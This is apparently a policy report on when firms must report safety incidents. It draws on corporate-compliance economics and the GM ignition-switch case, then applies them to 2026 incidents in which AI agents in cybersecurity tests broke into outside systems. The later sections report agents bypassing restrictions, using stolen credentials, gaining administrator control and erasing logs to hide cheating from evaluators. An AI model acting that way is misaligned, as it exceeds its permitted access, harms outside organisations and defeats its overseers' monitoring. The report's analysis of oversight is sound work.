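- **How the authority found the violation.** A firm that has investigated is more likely to be caught through its own documents, so the fine should be lower when such documents turn up. In their example, the fine without documents is eight times the harm. Their text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, though the sums balance at one and a third.
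- **Whether the firm disclosed the violation.** A lower fine rewards firms that look and tell, but a firm might disclose its minor violations to draw attention away from a serious one.
- **Whether the firm would have repaired the fault.** The authority adds a penalty when it finds a fault so cheap to repair that any firm that had looked would have fixed it.

The first suits AI developers, whose agents produce detailed logs. If a careful internal record usually led to a lower penalty, a developer's lawyers would have less reason to discourage engineers from writing things down. The third would be harder to apply because the authority would need to know what repairing a model would have cost.

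### Less monitoring instead of slower inquiry

An earlier trigger reduces the benefit of delaying an inquiry, but it gives the firm a reason to avoid noticing anomalies. In the model, the firm loses an average of 1.2 from an unnoticed anomaly because outsiders may expose a real incident. Under a determination trigger, the average loss from a noticed anomaly is the same, because the firm can ignore it. Under the suspicion trigger, the firm loses 10 by reporting a noticed anomaly and 1 by investigating it, and recovers an average of 1.6 from repairs, for a net loss of 9.4.

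Over a year with 100 such anomalies, a firm that monitors under the suspicion trigger loses 940, while a firm that doesn't monitor expects to lose 120. The authority could raise the penalty for incidents that outsiders expose, but the loss from exposure would have to rise from 20 to about 157 before monitoring left the firm better off. A discovery trigger has the same weakness, because the clock can't start on something the firm never sees.

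The contrast is clearer with stronger leads. If an anomaly has a 50% chance of being reportable, noticing it under a determination trigger saves the firm 1, because investigating it costs 2 on average and missing it costs 3. Under the suspicion trigger, noticing it costs the firm 7, which is 4 more than missing it.

A cheap initial notice can restore the incentive to monitor. If the first notice costs 1 and confirmation costs another 2, each anomaly the firm notices costs it 0.8 on average, less than the 1.2 it would lose by staying ignorant, so it has reason both to monitor and to investigate. The firm would also investigate under a determination trigger if the whole report cost only 3, so much of the improvement comes from cheaper reporting rather than the earlier trigger. But cheap notices matter more under a suspicion trigger, because the firm has to file a notice for every anomaly rather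 than for one in five.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed a similar problem with companies that monitor their employees. Monitoring deters some misconduct, which reduces the company's fines, but it also makes the remaining misconduct easier for the government to detect, which increases them. In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each case. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detecting each case rises to one in two.

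| | Violations | Chance of detection | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | 1 × the fine |
| Monitoring | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 × the fine, plus the cost of monitoring |

The company won't monitor, however high the fine is. A larger fine gives it even less reason to monitor, because the difference between the two rows grows with the fine.

The balance may be even less favourable for an AI developer. Employees behave better when they know that someone is watching and could punish them, but monitoring an AI agent reduces later incidents mainly if the developer uses the results to retrain or restrict it, which costs more money. However, a monitor that can stop an agent mid-action may prevent harm directly.

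Arlen and Kraakman propose making monitoring itself a duty. If a company is fined only when it fails to monitor properly, and the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, then monitoring is cheaper than paying the fine. They prefer a mixed system in which a company that monitors, investigates and reports still pays something for the harm, but much less than one that doesn't.

Such a duty requires someone to define proper monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a poorly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability might produce none. But any specification leaves gaps. Polinsky and Shavell note that US mattress makers had to test whether their products resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. A rule that required AI developers to monitor agents' commands could also leave out the training runs in which the agents learned to issue them.

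Arnold and Llerena see the same shift in AI laws that attach reporting duties to risk assessments. If a developer must report only what an assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the developer has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They recommend minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that looking for problems doesn't lead to punishment. They also favour periodic reports on unreleased models, due whether or not the company has found an incident.

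### Losses, witnesses and penalties

Firms often investigate quickly to stop their own losses, as a bank does when its payment system fails. Early repair may then matter far more to the firm than avoiding a report. An AI developer has the same incentive when a fault disrupts its own service or could leak its model's weights, but a weaker one when the damage is on someone else's network. The developer may still want to learn from the incident for future models, but its engineers can do that without deciding whether the incident was reportable.

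An outsider may also disclose the incident first. Arnold and Llerena recount that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. A developer that expects a victim to trace an attack has good reason to investigate first. This pressure is strong when the victim can see the damage and identify its source, but it largely disappears when a model deceives its developer inside the developer's own systems, because there may be no outside victim to report it.

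Staff can fill some of that gap. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes a central office that would investigate tips and pay or protect the people who provide them, as US financial regulators do. It predicts that such a programme would help uncover breaches of other AI rules. But employees can usually reveal only what someone has already found, and a firm may decide not to investigate if it fears that doing so would create several potential whistleblowers. Whistleblowing therefore guards better against hiding an investigation's results than against failing to investigate, unless staff can also report that managers refused to do so.

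Heavy penalties for concealment can outweigh the cost of reporting, at least for a firm that knows what it has done. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that such a firm will report if reporting costs no more than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a developer in Illinois faced the maximum $1 million penalty for a first violation and a 10% chance of detection, it would report only if it expected reporting to cost $100,000 or less, and bad publicity could easily cost a large developer more than that.

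Kaplow and Shavell's main model assumes that people know whether they have caused harm, though their closing remarks acknowledge that a firm may not know, for instance, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A firm that has never investigated an incident is in much the same position. Under a pure determination trigger, it may not be legally concealing anything, because its duty to report hasn't begun.

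The threat also depends on whether the authority investigates. Gerlach (2013), in *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards*, analysed authorities that can't commit to a given level of investigation. In his model, stronger incentives to self-report go with less investigation, and violators are certain to come forward only if they receive full amnesty. He also found that self-reporting schemes are inefficient when the harm is great. An AI regulator with few investigators may therefore struggle to pressure developers into reporting, and full amnesty would be hard to justify after a serious incident.

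Penalties deter slow investigation better when the law punishes the delay itself. European privacy regulators, for example, can penalize a company that is slow to act on an alert. The regulator still needs evidence of when the alert arrived and what a competent firm would have done next, and a firm that monitors less will have fewer alerts to explain.

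## Legal limits on how long a firm may take to decide

A law can let a firm investigate before reporting but still limit how long the investigation takes. It can treat the firm as knowing what a competent firm would have known by then (constructive knowledge), or it can set a deadline for the investigation. US regulators apply constructive knowledge to car makers and set investigation deadlines for makers of consumer products and nuclear equipment.

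### Car makers: five working days from a decision

Car makers must report a safety defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, within five working days of determining that it exists. The statute behind this deadline applies once a maker learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. Read literally, it doesn't require a maker that never decides to report. Ford and the tyre maker Firestone made a similar argument in 2000, saying they hadn't had to report a series of fatal tyre failures because they had not determined that a safety defect existed.

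NHTSA and the courts don't let a maker avoid the reporting duty by declining to reach a conclusion. In a settlement with Hyundai, NHTSA counted the five working days from when a maker "knew or should have known" of a defect. According to Safety Research & Strategies, NHTSA's chief counsel warned industry lawyers that their clients could not delay a finding while a problem went through several committees. The hypothetical firm had good evidence on day 14 and made its determination on day 40, so its deadline is day 47 under the literal reading and day 21 under NHTSA's.

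The government must still prove that a defect existed. In 1983 it sued General Motors (GM) over its 1980 "X-cars", alleging that GM had determined, or should have determined, that the rear wheels locked too early under braking. Before the launch, a GM task force had investigated the problem and unanimously recommended going ahead. After a trial that ran intermittently for 14 months, Jackson (1987), in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, dismissed every claim about late notice and inadequate recalls. The judge also described the government's burden more strictly than NHTSA does, saying the government had to show that the maker knew of the defect and had made a good-faith determination that it affected safety. A maker accused of ignoring what it should have known can still quote that description in its defense.

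### The ignition switch

GM's best-known late report concerned an ignition switch that turned too easily, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the switch out of the "run" position, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have played a part, while Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to it.

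The fullest chronology is a statement of facts that GM admitted to be true, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the ignition switch did not meet GM's specification. The engineer responsible for it wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead.

GM opened its first engineering inquiry in November 2004, after drivers reported stalls. The engineers did not regard a stall as a safety problem and had not realised that the airbags would fail too, so they judged possible repairs largely by cost. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), which GM commissioned, describes a March 2005 committee presentation that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without acting. It rejected even a better key that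 would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

A separate group at GM investigated faults in cars already on the road. In the summer of 2005 it raised the switch at the first meeting in the recall process, where managers decided it was not a safety issue. GM then sent its dealers a bulletin about the switch. A senior manager had the word "stall" left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

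In April 2006 the engineer who had let the switch into production approved a stronger one but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later found that only the older cars had the problem, but for years they could not explain why.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In 2007 a police officer in Wisconsin and researchers at Indiana University each attributed an airbag failure in a fatal Cobalt crash to the position of the key. NHTSA also asked GM that spring about the high number of complaints that airbags had not inflated. GM put the matter on the agenda for the first stage of its recall process, but its investigators did not pursue it.

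On 27 July 2011, GM lawyers handling claims over the crashes arranged a meeting with the investigators, and GM assigned someone to the case, who had made little progress by March 2012. Later that month, a group of engineers visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily one Cobalt's switch turned, and sent a colleague to a bait shop for fish-weighing scales to measure the force. The next day, one of them told his boss that the switch was the probable cause. Measurements with better instruments on a second visit on 22 May confirmed that the force needed to turn the switch was below specification in most of the cars from the 2003 to 2007 model years.

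GM took another 20 months to report the defect. Managers wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why newer cars were unaffected, and they discussed this outside the formal recall process. In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash showed the switch engineer x-rays of an old switch and a new one. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM hired an outside expert to study the question, and its own investigator paused his work.

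The case entered the formal process on 5 November 2013, after about 804 days of investigation. Two days later, GM told NHTSA that it took an average of 13 days to get from that point to a recall decision. GM postponed the case twice, and in December the deciding committee asked for more study. The committee voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, 87 days after the case entered the formal process.

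GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, the fifth working day after the vote. Measured from its own determination, GM was exactly on time.

### Why no one decided

Valukas, a lawyer, and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He blamed much of GM's delay on its early decision that the switch was not a safety matter. After that, GM gave the problem less attention and gave cost far too much weight, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

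GM's structure made that mistake hard to correct. Only a committee of three vice presidents could decide that a safety defect existed, and no employee could report one to NHTSA without its decision. A problem had to pass through several other groups before reaching the committee. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that Valukas found the switch had been through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not tell who made decisions. Staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing to something as an empty gesture.

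Managers also confused deciding that a defect existed with knowing how to repair it, although the duty to report did not depend on having a repair. In July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers had not yet found a fix, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas told senators that GM's staff had shown no urgency even as the evidence against the switch grew. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) calls his report a corporate defence and accuses him of omitting evidence that GM's top managers already considered stalling to be a safety defect. If the group is right, the 2005 classification looks less like an honest mistake. Valukas's firm also represented GM in its 2015 settlement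 with prosecutors, so the report's account of motives calls for caution. The dates are more reliable because GM admitted most of them.

### Proving the date of knowledge

In May 2014 GM signed a consent order with NHTSA and admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline. It paid $35 million, then the maximum for a related series of violations, or about $16 for each of the 2.19 million recalled cars. Without that cap, the law would have allowed a penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle, or about $15 billion in total. The U.S. Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million, and it now stands at about $139 million.

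The admission did not include the date when GM should have reported. There were several candidates:

| Possible date of knowledge | What had happened | Time until GM's report |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Two safety executives confirmed in a test drive that a driver's knee could switch off a Cobalt | 8 years 8 months |
| November 2009 | GM was aware of the problem by this date, as PBS reported when NHTSA announced the penalty | 4 years 3 months |
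| March 2010 | GM recalled Cobalts for another fault, accepting that loss of power steering alone was a safety defect | 3 years 11 months |
| 22 May 2012 | Measurements confirmed that the switches were too weak | 20 months |
| 31 January 2014 | The committee voted for a recall | 7 days |

Prosecutors chose the spring of 2012. That date was easier to prove than the earlier ones because engineers had measured the switches and told their managers the results. To prove 2005, prosecutors would have had to argue about what the engineers should have understood.

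Proving even the 2012 date required unusual access to evidence. GM volunteered documents that legal privilege would normally have protected, and lawyers for crash victims had already found the dealer bulletin and questioned the engineer under oath. A regulator facing an uncooperative firm would have less evidence.

Congress has set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts about the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM forfeited $900 million, most of what it paid the government, in return for a deferred prosecution on those charges. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

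In 2020 Hyundai agreed to a $140 million penalty over two engine recalls. It had to pay $54 million within 60 days, spend $40 million on safety data systems and a test laboratory, and pay the other $46 million only if it broke the agreement or the law. Hyundai disputed NHTSA's claims that the recalls were late and some reports inaccurate, and the settlement does not establish when Hyundai should have acted. Hyundai had argued in 2015 that the fault was not safety-related, because most drivers heard a noise or saw a warning light before the engine could stall. Warranty records could show when Hyundai first heard of stalls, but not when it should have judged them dangerous.

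The government lost the X-car case, the GM case ended in an admission, and the Hyundai case ended in a disputed settlement. None produced a court ruling on when a maker should have known of a defect. The threat of such a ruling still encourages settlements, but a large penalty does not prove that the regulator could have established when the maker should have known.

To establish constructive knowledge, a regulator needs evidence of what information reached the firm, when, and who read it, which can come from complaint logs, repair tickets, test results and emails. It may also need an expert to explain what a competent team would have concluded from that information. A firm can make this harder by keeping related facts in separate departments, sending them through lawyers or choosing its words carefully, as GM did in its bulletin. Like a reasonable-belief test, constructive knowledge can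 also leave an honest firm unsure of its deadline until the deadline has passed.

### Ten days to investigate a consumer product

Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products must report certain hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a hazard exists. If the information is unclear, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the firm time to investigate, normally no more than 10 working days. A firm that wants more time must show that it is reasonable.

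At the end of the 10 days, the Commission treats the firm as having everything a diligent investigation would have found. The hypothetical firm had good evidence on day 14, so its report would be due on day 15. If it had ignored the day 10 alert, the investigation period would have ended on day 24 and the report would have been due on day 25. Ignoring the alert would therefore delay the deadline by at most 10 days. It might not delay it at all, because another section of the code, *Imputed knowledge*, treats a firm as knowing whatever due care would have revealed.

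Under that section, the firm also has the information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to see its significance, and the Commission assumes that it reaches management within days. Under this rule, a company organised like GM could not wait for three vice presidents to meet.

This rule doesn't cover cars, but GM's dates show how much earlier it could require a report. Ten working days from the lawyers' meeting of 27 July 2011 ended on 10 August. Once GM's engineers went to a salvage yard, they found the probable cause in about a day, so a diligent investigation could plausibly have found it by then. Under the rule, GM's report would have been due on 11 August 2011, two and a half years before it filed.

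The regulator relies mainly on the date the first information arrived, which it can usually get from an email or complaint log. It may still need an expert to say what a diligent investigation would have found. A firm could argue that its case was unusually complex, or that the first complaint was too vague to start the investigation period. The short deadline also leads to some unnecessary reports.

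### Sixty days, or an interim report

Companies that build, run or supply US nuclear facilities have longer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives a company 60 days from discovering a departure from technical requirements to work out whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard. If the company can't finish in time, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report by day 60, describing the problem and stating when the evaluation will be complete.

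The rule also sets deadlines for what follows an evaluation. If the company finds a defect, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person has two days to notify the Commission. The hypothetical firm, which decided on day 40, would have to give notice by day 49. If it had not yet decided, its interim report would be due on day 70. A supplier that lacks the expertise to evaluate a problem must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it themselves.

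A company can file an interim report without admitting a hazard. The Commission only has to show that 60 days passed after discovery without an evaluation or a report, not that the company should have found a hazard. The later written report must also give the date the company obtained the information, which makes a long delay visible.

Under the rule, the regulator may have to wait two months, which is too long if the danger is immediate. It also doesn't limit how late a completion date a company can give in its interim report. A company could gain more time by delaying when it records an anomaly as a departure from requirements. The regulator would then need the original test results or maintenance tickets to show that staff had found it earlier.

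### How the deadlines compare

The table shows when the hypothetical firm would have to report if it investigated and decided on day 40, and if it ignored the alert. The table assumes that the alert counts as discovery or awareness, and that a diligent firm would have had good evidence by day 14.

| Rule | Firm decides on day 40 | Firm ignores the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Car defects, read literally | Day 47 | No deadline |
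| Car defects, NHTSA's reading | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Consumer products | Day 15 | Day 25 at the latest |
| Nuclear equipment | Day 49 | Day 70, interim report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Day 14 | Day 25 |
| EU financial firms, DORA | Day 40 | No deadline |

Article 73's outer limit is much like the nuclear deadline. To enforce it, the regulator needs a record of when the firm became aware of the incident, such as a support ticket, though the firm can dispute what counts as awareness. DORA's limit no longer applies if the firm has not classified the incident within a day. Staged reports, as under NIS2, make an early deadline easier to meet but don't make a firm become aware of an incident any sooner. A firm can also leave the worst part out of its first notice, as Cruise did, unless the regulator can check the notice against the firm's own records.

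Deadlines also help little when a firm decides promptly but wrongly. GM's managers concluded in 2005 that the ignition switch was not a safety issue, and a 60-day limit might only have led them to that conclusion sooner. A firm that decides wrongly can still be held to constructive knowledge, since American courts presume that a defect involving loss of control is an unreasonable risk. But the regulator can't challenge a judgement it hasn't heard about, as with Boeing's faulty alert.

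After the Ford and Firestone affair, Congress tried to get information to NHTSA earlier. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* requires manufacturers to submit data that may point to a defect, even if they have not yet determined that one exists. The data can help NHTSA find patterns to ask about, but don't necessarily reveal the cause. NHTSA was asking GM about Cobalt airbags in 2007 but did not learn about the faulty ignition switch until 2014.

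The 2014 consent order went further. It required GM to give NHTSA, every month for a year, a list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, whether or not they had reached a conclusion. It also required GM, with no end date, to stop postponing recall meetings because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. Such a list takes a firm little work to compile, but the regulator has to sort through many issues that turn out not to be safety defects. GM could have avoided listing a problem by keeping it from its investigators, and NHTSA would have needed internal emails or a whistleblower to find out.

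## How AI incidents come to be attributed, and how long it takes

General Motors took years to decide what was wrong with its ignition switch, but nobody had to ask whose switch it was. After an AI incident, even that may be unknown. Before anyone can be sure that an incident is reportable, they may have to answer four questions:

1. Did something happen?
2. Was an AI system involved?
3. Whose system was it?
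4. Did it cause the harm, or otherwise meet the legal definition?

Different people usually hold the evidence for each answer, and the incidents that came to light in 2026 got stuck at different points on this list.

### An intruder without an owner

On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face reported an intrusion into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*). Its staff had used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. They did not know which model powered the agents. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor it.

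OpenAI did not know who was behind the intrusion either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July an alert led its staff to unexpected behaviour by agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

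The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the third question took nine days to answer from the start of the intrusion. That was quick, and it depended on both companies keeping records and being willing to compare them. If the intruder had run an open-weight model on its own machines, there would have been no developer's log to compare.

An incident sometimes involves more than one AI system. At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described attackers who split an operation into steps, giving the simpler ones to open-weight models and the rest to frontier models. At the same hearing, a witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks expected it to be very difficult to tell which attacks had come through a frontier model (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

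Two other witnesses discussed recent attacks on water systems in Minnesota. Guru said there was no known use of AI in them. A speaker from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models against control systems of this kind, though it is unclear whether he meant the same attacks. If a reporting duty applies only when AI was involved, and nobody can establish whether it was, the reporting deadline may never start to run.

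### Four dates and eight deadlines

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before 19 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

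The table applies the two common reporting windows to each date. It ignores, for now, whether any law covered the events.

| Date | What OpenAI had | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert, traced to its own agents | 30 June | 12 July |
| 4 July | An outage, explained the next day | 7 July | 19 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity, with no known link to Hugging Face | 22 July | 3 August |
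| 20 July | A probable link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before every deadline if the clock starts on either of the last two dates. If it starts on 27 June, the statement came 21 days after the 72-hour deadline and nine days after the 15-day one. The two earliest deadlines, 30 June and 7 July, fell before the agents had reached Hugging Face's production systems.

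An early report might not have prevented the intrusion. A report on 30 June would have described agents misusing an internal service and the staff's view that the test could continue. By 7 July OpenAI knew much more, and an official who read about an administrator-level compromise might well have asked why the tests were restarting that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the 27 June alert and signs that an internal team had seen in May as missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

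It may also be inaccurate to call 20 July the day of OpenAI's determination. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were *likely* to have been involved, which is closer to reasonable belief. To make a determination, it would also have to conclude that the incident met the legal definition. At the hearing three weeks later, OpenAI's John Lindsay said he could not yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification". If only a determination could start the reporting period, it might still not have started by then.

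### One incident or several

The two earlier rows in the table matter to the Hugging Face case only if the June events and the July intrusion were the same incident. Both involved the same kind of test, and in both the agents used the same internal service to pass messages to one another. OpenAI says it trained the model behind some of the July agents while the earlier messages were circulating. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined 26 June to 13 July as a single period, according to Mission Local.

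The argument for counting two incidents is that there was a break between them. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July and made changes before restarting its tests. The agents then exploited a different weakness, and only after that did they break into Hugging Face's production systems.

The incident could also be dated earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour to 8 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used other people's credentials on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has found no evidence tying this to the July intrusion. If the incident began when the behaviour did, a 15-day reporting deadline could have passed in early June.

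Treating the events as two incidents with a shared background is more workable for a reporting law, because nobody can discover a break-in before it happens. But it also makes the definition of an incident more important. A duty to report agents taking control of their developer's own systems would have started by 5 July, while a duty to report only harm to outsiders would have started about two weeks later.

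### Below California's threshold

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force that summer. At the 10 August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the office that receives the reports, said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He added that the state's information about the recent incidents came from voluntary disclosure. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

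Snow did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, summed up the thresholds for him as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. She left out deception, the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm.

Arnold and Llerena had worked through the definition in July. They thought that only deception could apply, and divided it into three elements:

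- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably met, because the test measured hacking skill on a set task and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.
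- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest to satisfy. The incident had caused little financial loss and no injury, and was a long way from the mass harm the law describes.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, while leaving room for the opposite view.

OpenAI's technical report, published after the hearing, bears on two of these elements. It says that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. That looks more like deception than anything that was public in July, though OpenAI could still reply that test-marking software is not part of its "controls or monitoring". The report also calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". A regulator could quote that as evidence of increased risk, but would still have to connect the shift to the law's thresholds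 for catastrophic risk.

The state's answer may therefore be right, but it is less obvious than Snow's brief reply suggests. The disagreement shows that a firm could investigate in good faith for weeks and still be unsure whether it had a critical safety incident. OpenAI did not defend the threshold. Chen (2026) reported on 22 August, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that the company wanted SB 53 amended.

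Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly established when the company knew enough to act. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated, according to Mission Local. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told the same outlet that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. California's attorney general announced an investigation, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since promised internal alerts within 30 minutes of a problem, which could provide more exact dates for future incidents.

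### Medicare: 54 days, then 29 more

The victim noticed first in the Hugging Face case, but the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal came to light only because OpenAI reviewed its own records. Information Age sets out the dates from emails and messages released in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

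The notification lag was 83 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 afterwards. The split is approximate because 12 August is the latest possible date of the internal record, and someone may have spotted the intrusion earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) notes that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California. Counting from 18 June gives a lag of 84 days.

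The next table shows how late an email sent on 10 September would have been under each kind of rule, assuming that both discovery and reasonable belief occurred on 12 August.

| Rule | Report due | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from the event | 22 June | 80 |
| 24 hours from awareness, as under NIS2 | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 14 |
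| 72 hours from determination | Depends on OpenAI | Possibly none |

Under the rule in the last row, OpenAI would have been on time if it had made its determination on or after 7 September. It might have had good reasons to take that long, such as checking what the agent had retrieved or working through other cases from the same review. A regulator applying that rule would have had to find out whether it had such reasons, but could have applied the three rules before it using only the date on the internal record.

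Only the first of these rules could have shortened the first 54 days, and it would have set a deadline for a company that did not know it had anything to report. These deadlines are also hypothetical, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, nobody was hurt, and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. The government plans to introduce one in 2027.

Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI had emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it until the following afternoon. Staff began to check the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and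 the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the intrusion.

No reporting law would count those nine days against a company. But if the fault had still been exposing other agencies, those days would have mattered as much as a nine-day delay at OpenAI.

### Searching old test runs

Anthropic also had records of incidents it had not noticed. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on Thursday 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

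On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. It published its account on 30 July. If 24 July was the date of discovery, the notices went out on the last day of a 72-hour window, and a report under a 15-day rule would have been due on 8 August. Notifying victims differs from reporting to an authority, but the timing shows how quickly a firm can write a usable notice once it knows what to look for.

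Detection took much longer. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, at least 85 days before Anthropic found it. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything themselves. Without Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's response to it, the runs might have gone unread even longer.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had overlooked. The set included a fourth incident, from January, at least six months earlier. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

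The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. Few other developers could search that many transcripts. A small developer could have the evidence on its servers for years without being aware of it in any ordinary sense.

The outcome under a constructive-knowledge rule would depend on whether a careful developer would have read the January transcript in January. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But both believed the tests had no internet connection, so they had less reason to look for intrusions into real systems. Any developer running such tests after July 2026 would find it harder to make that argument.

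Outsiders can find incidents too. According to Mission Local, Reuters connected OpenAI in early September to an undisclosed case from May in which agents had taken over a German website. The Next Web reports that researchers also said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites. If those accounts are right, OpenAI's public record was still incomplete several weeks after its first disclosure.

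### An explanation that changed

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. On this account, Claude attacked real organisations because it believed they were part of the exercise.

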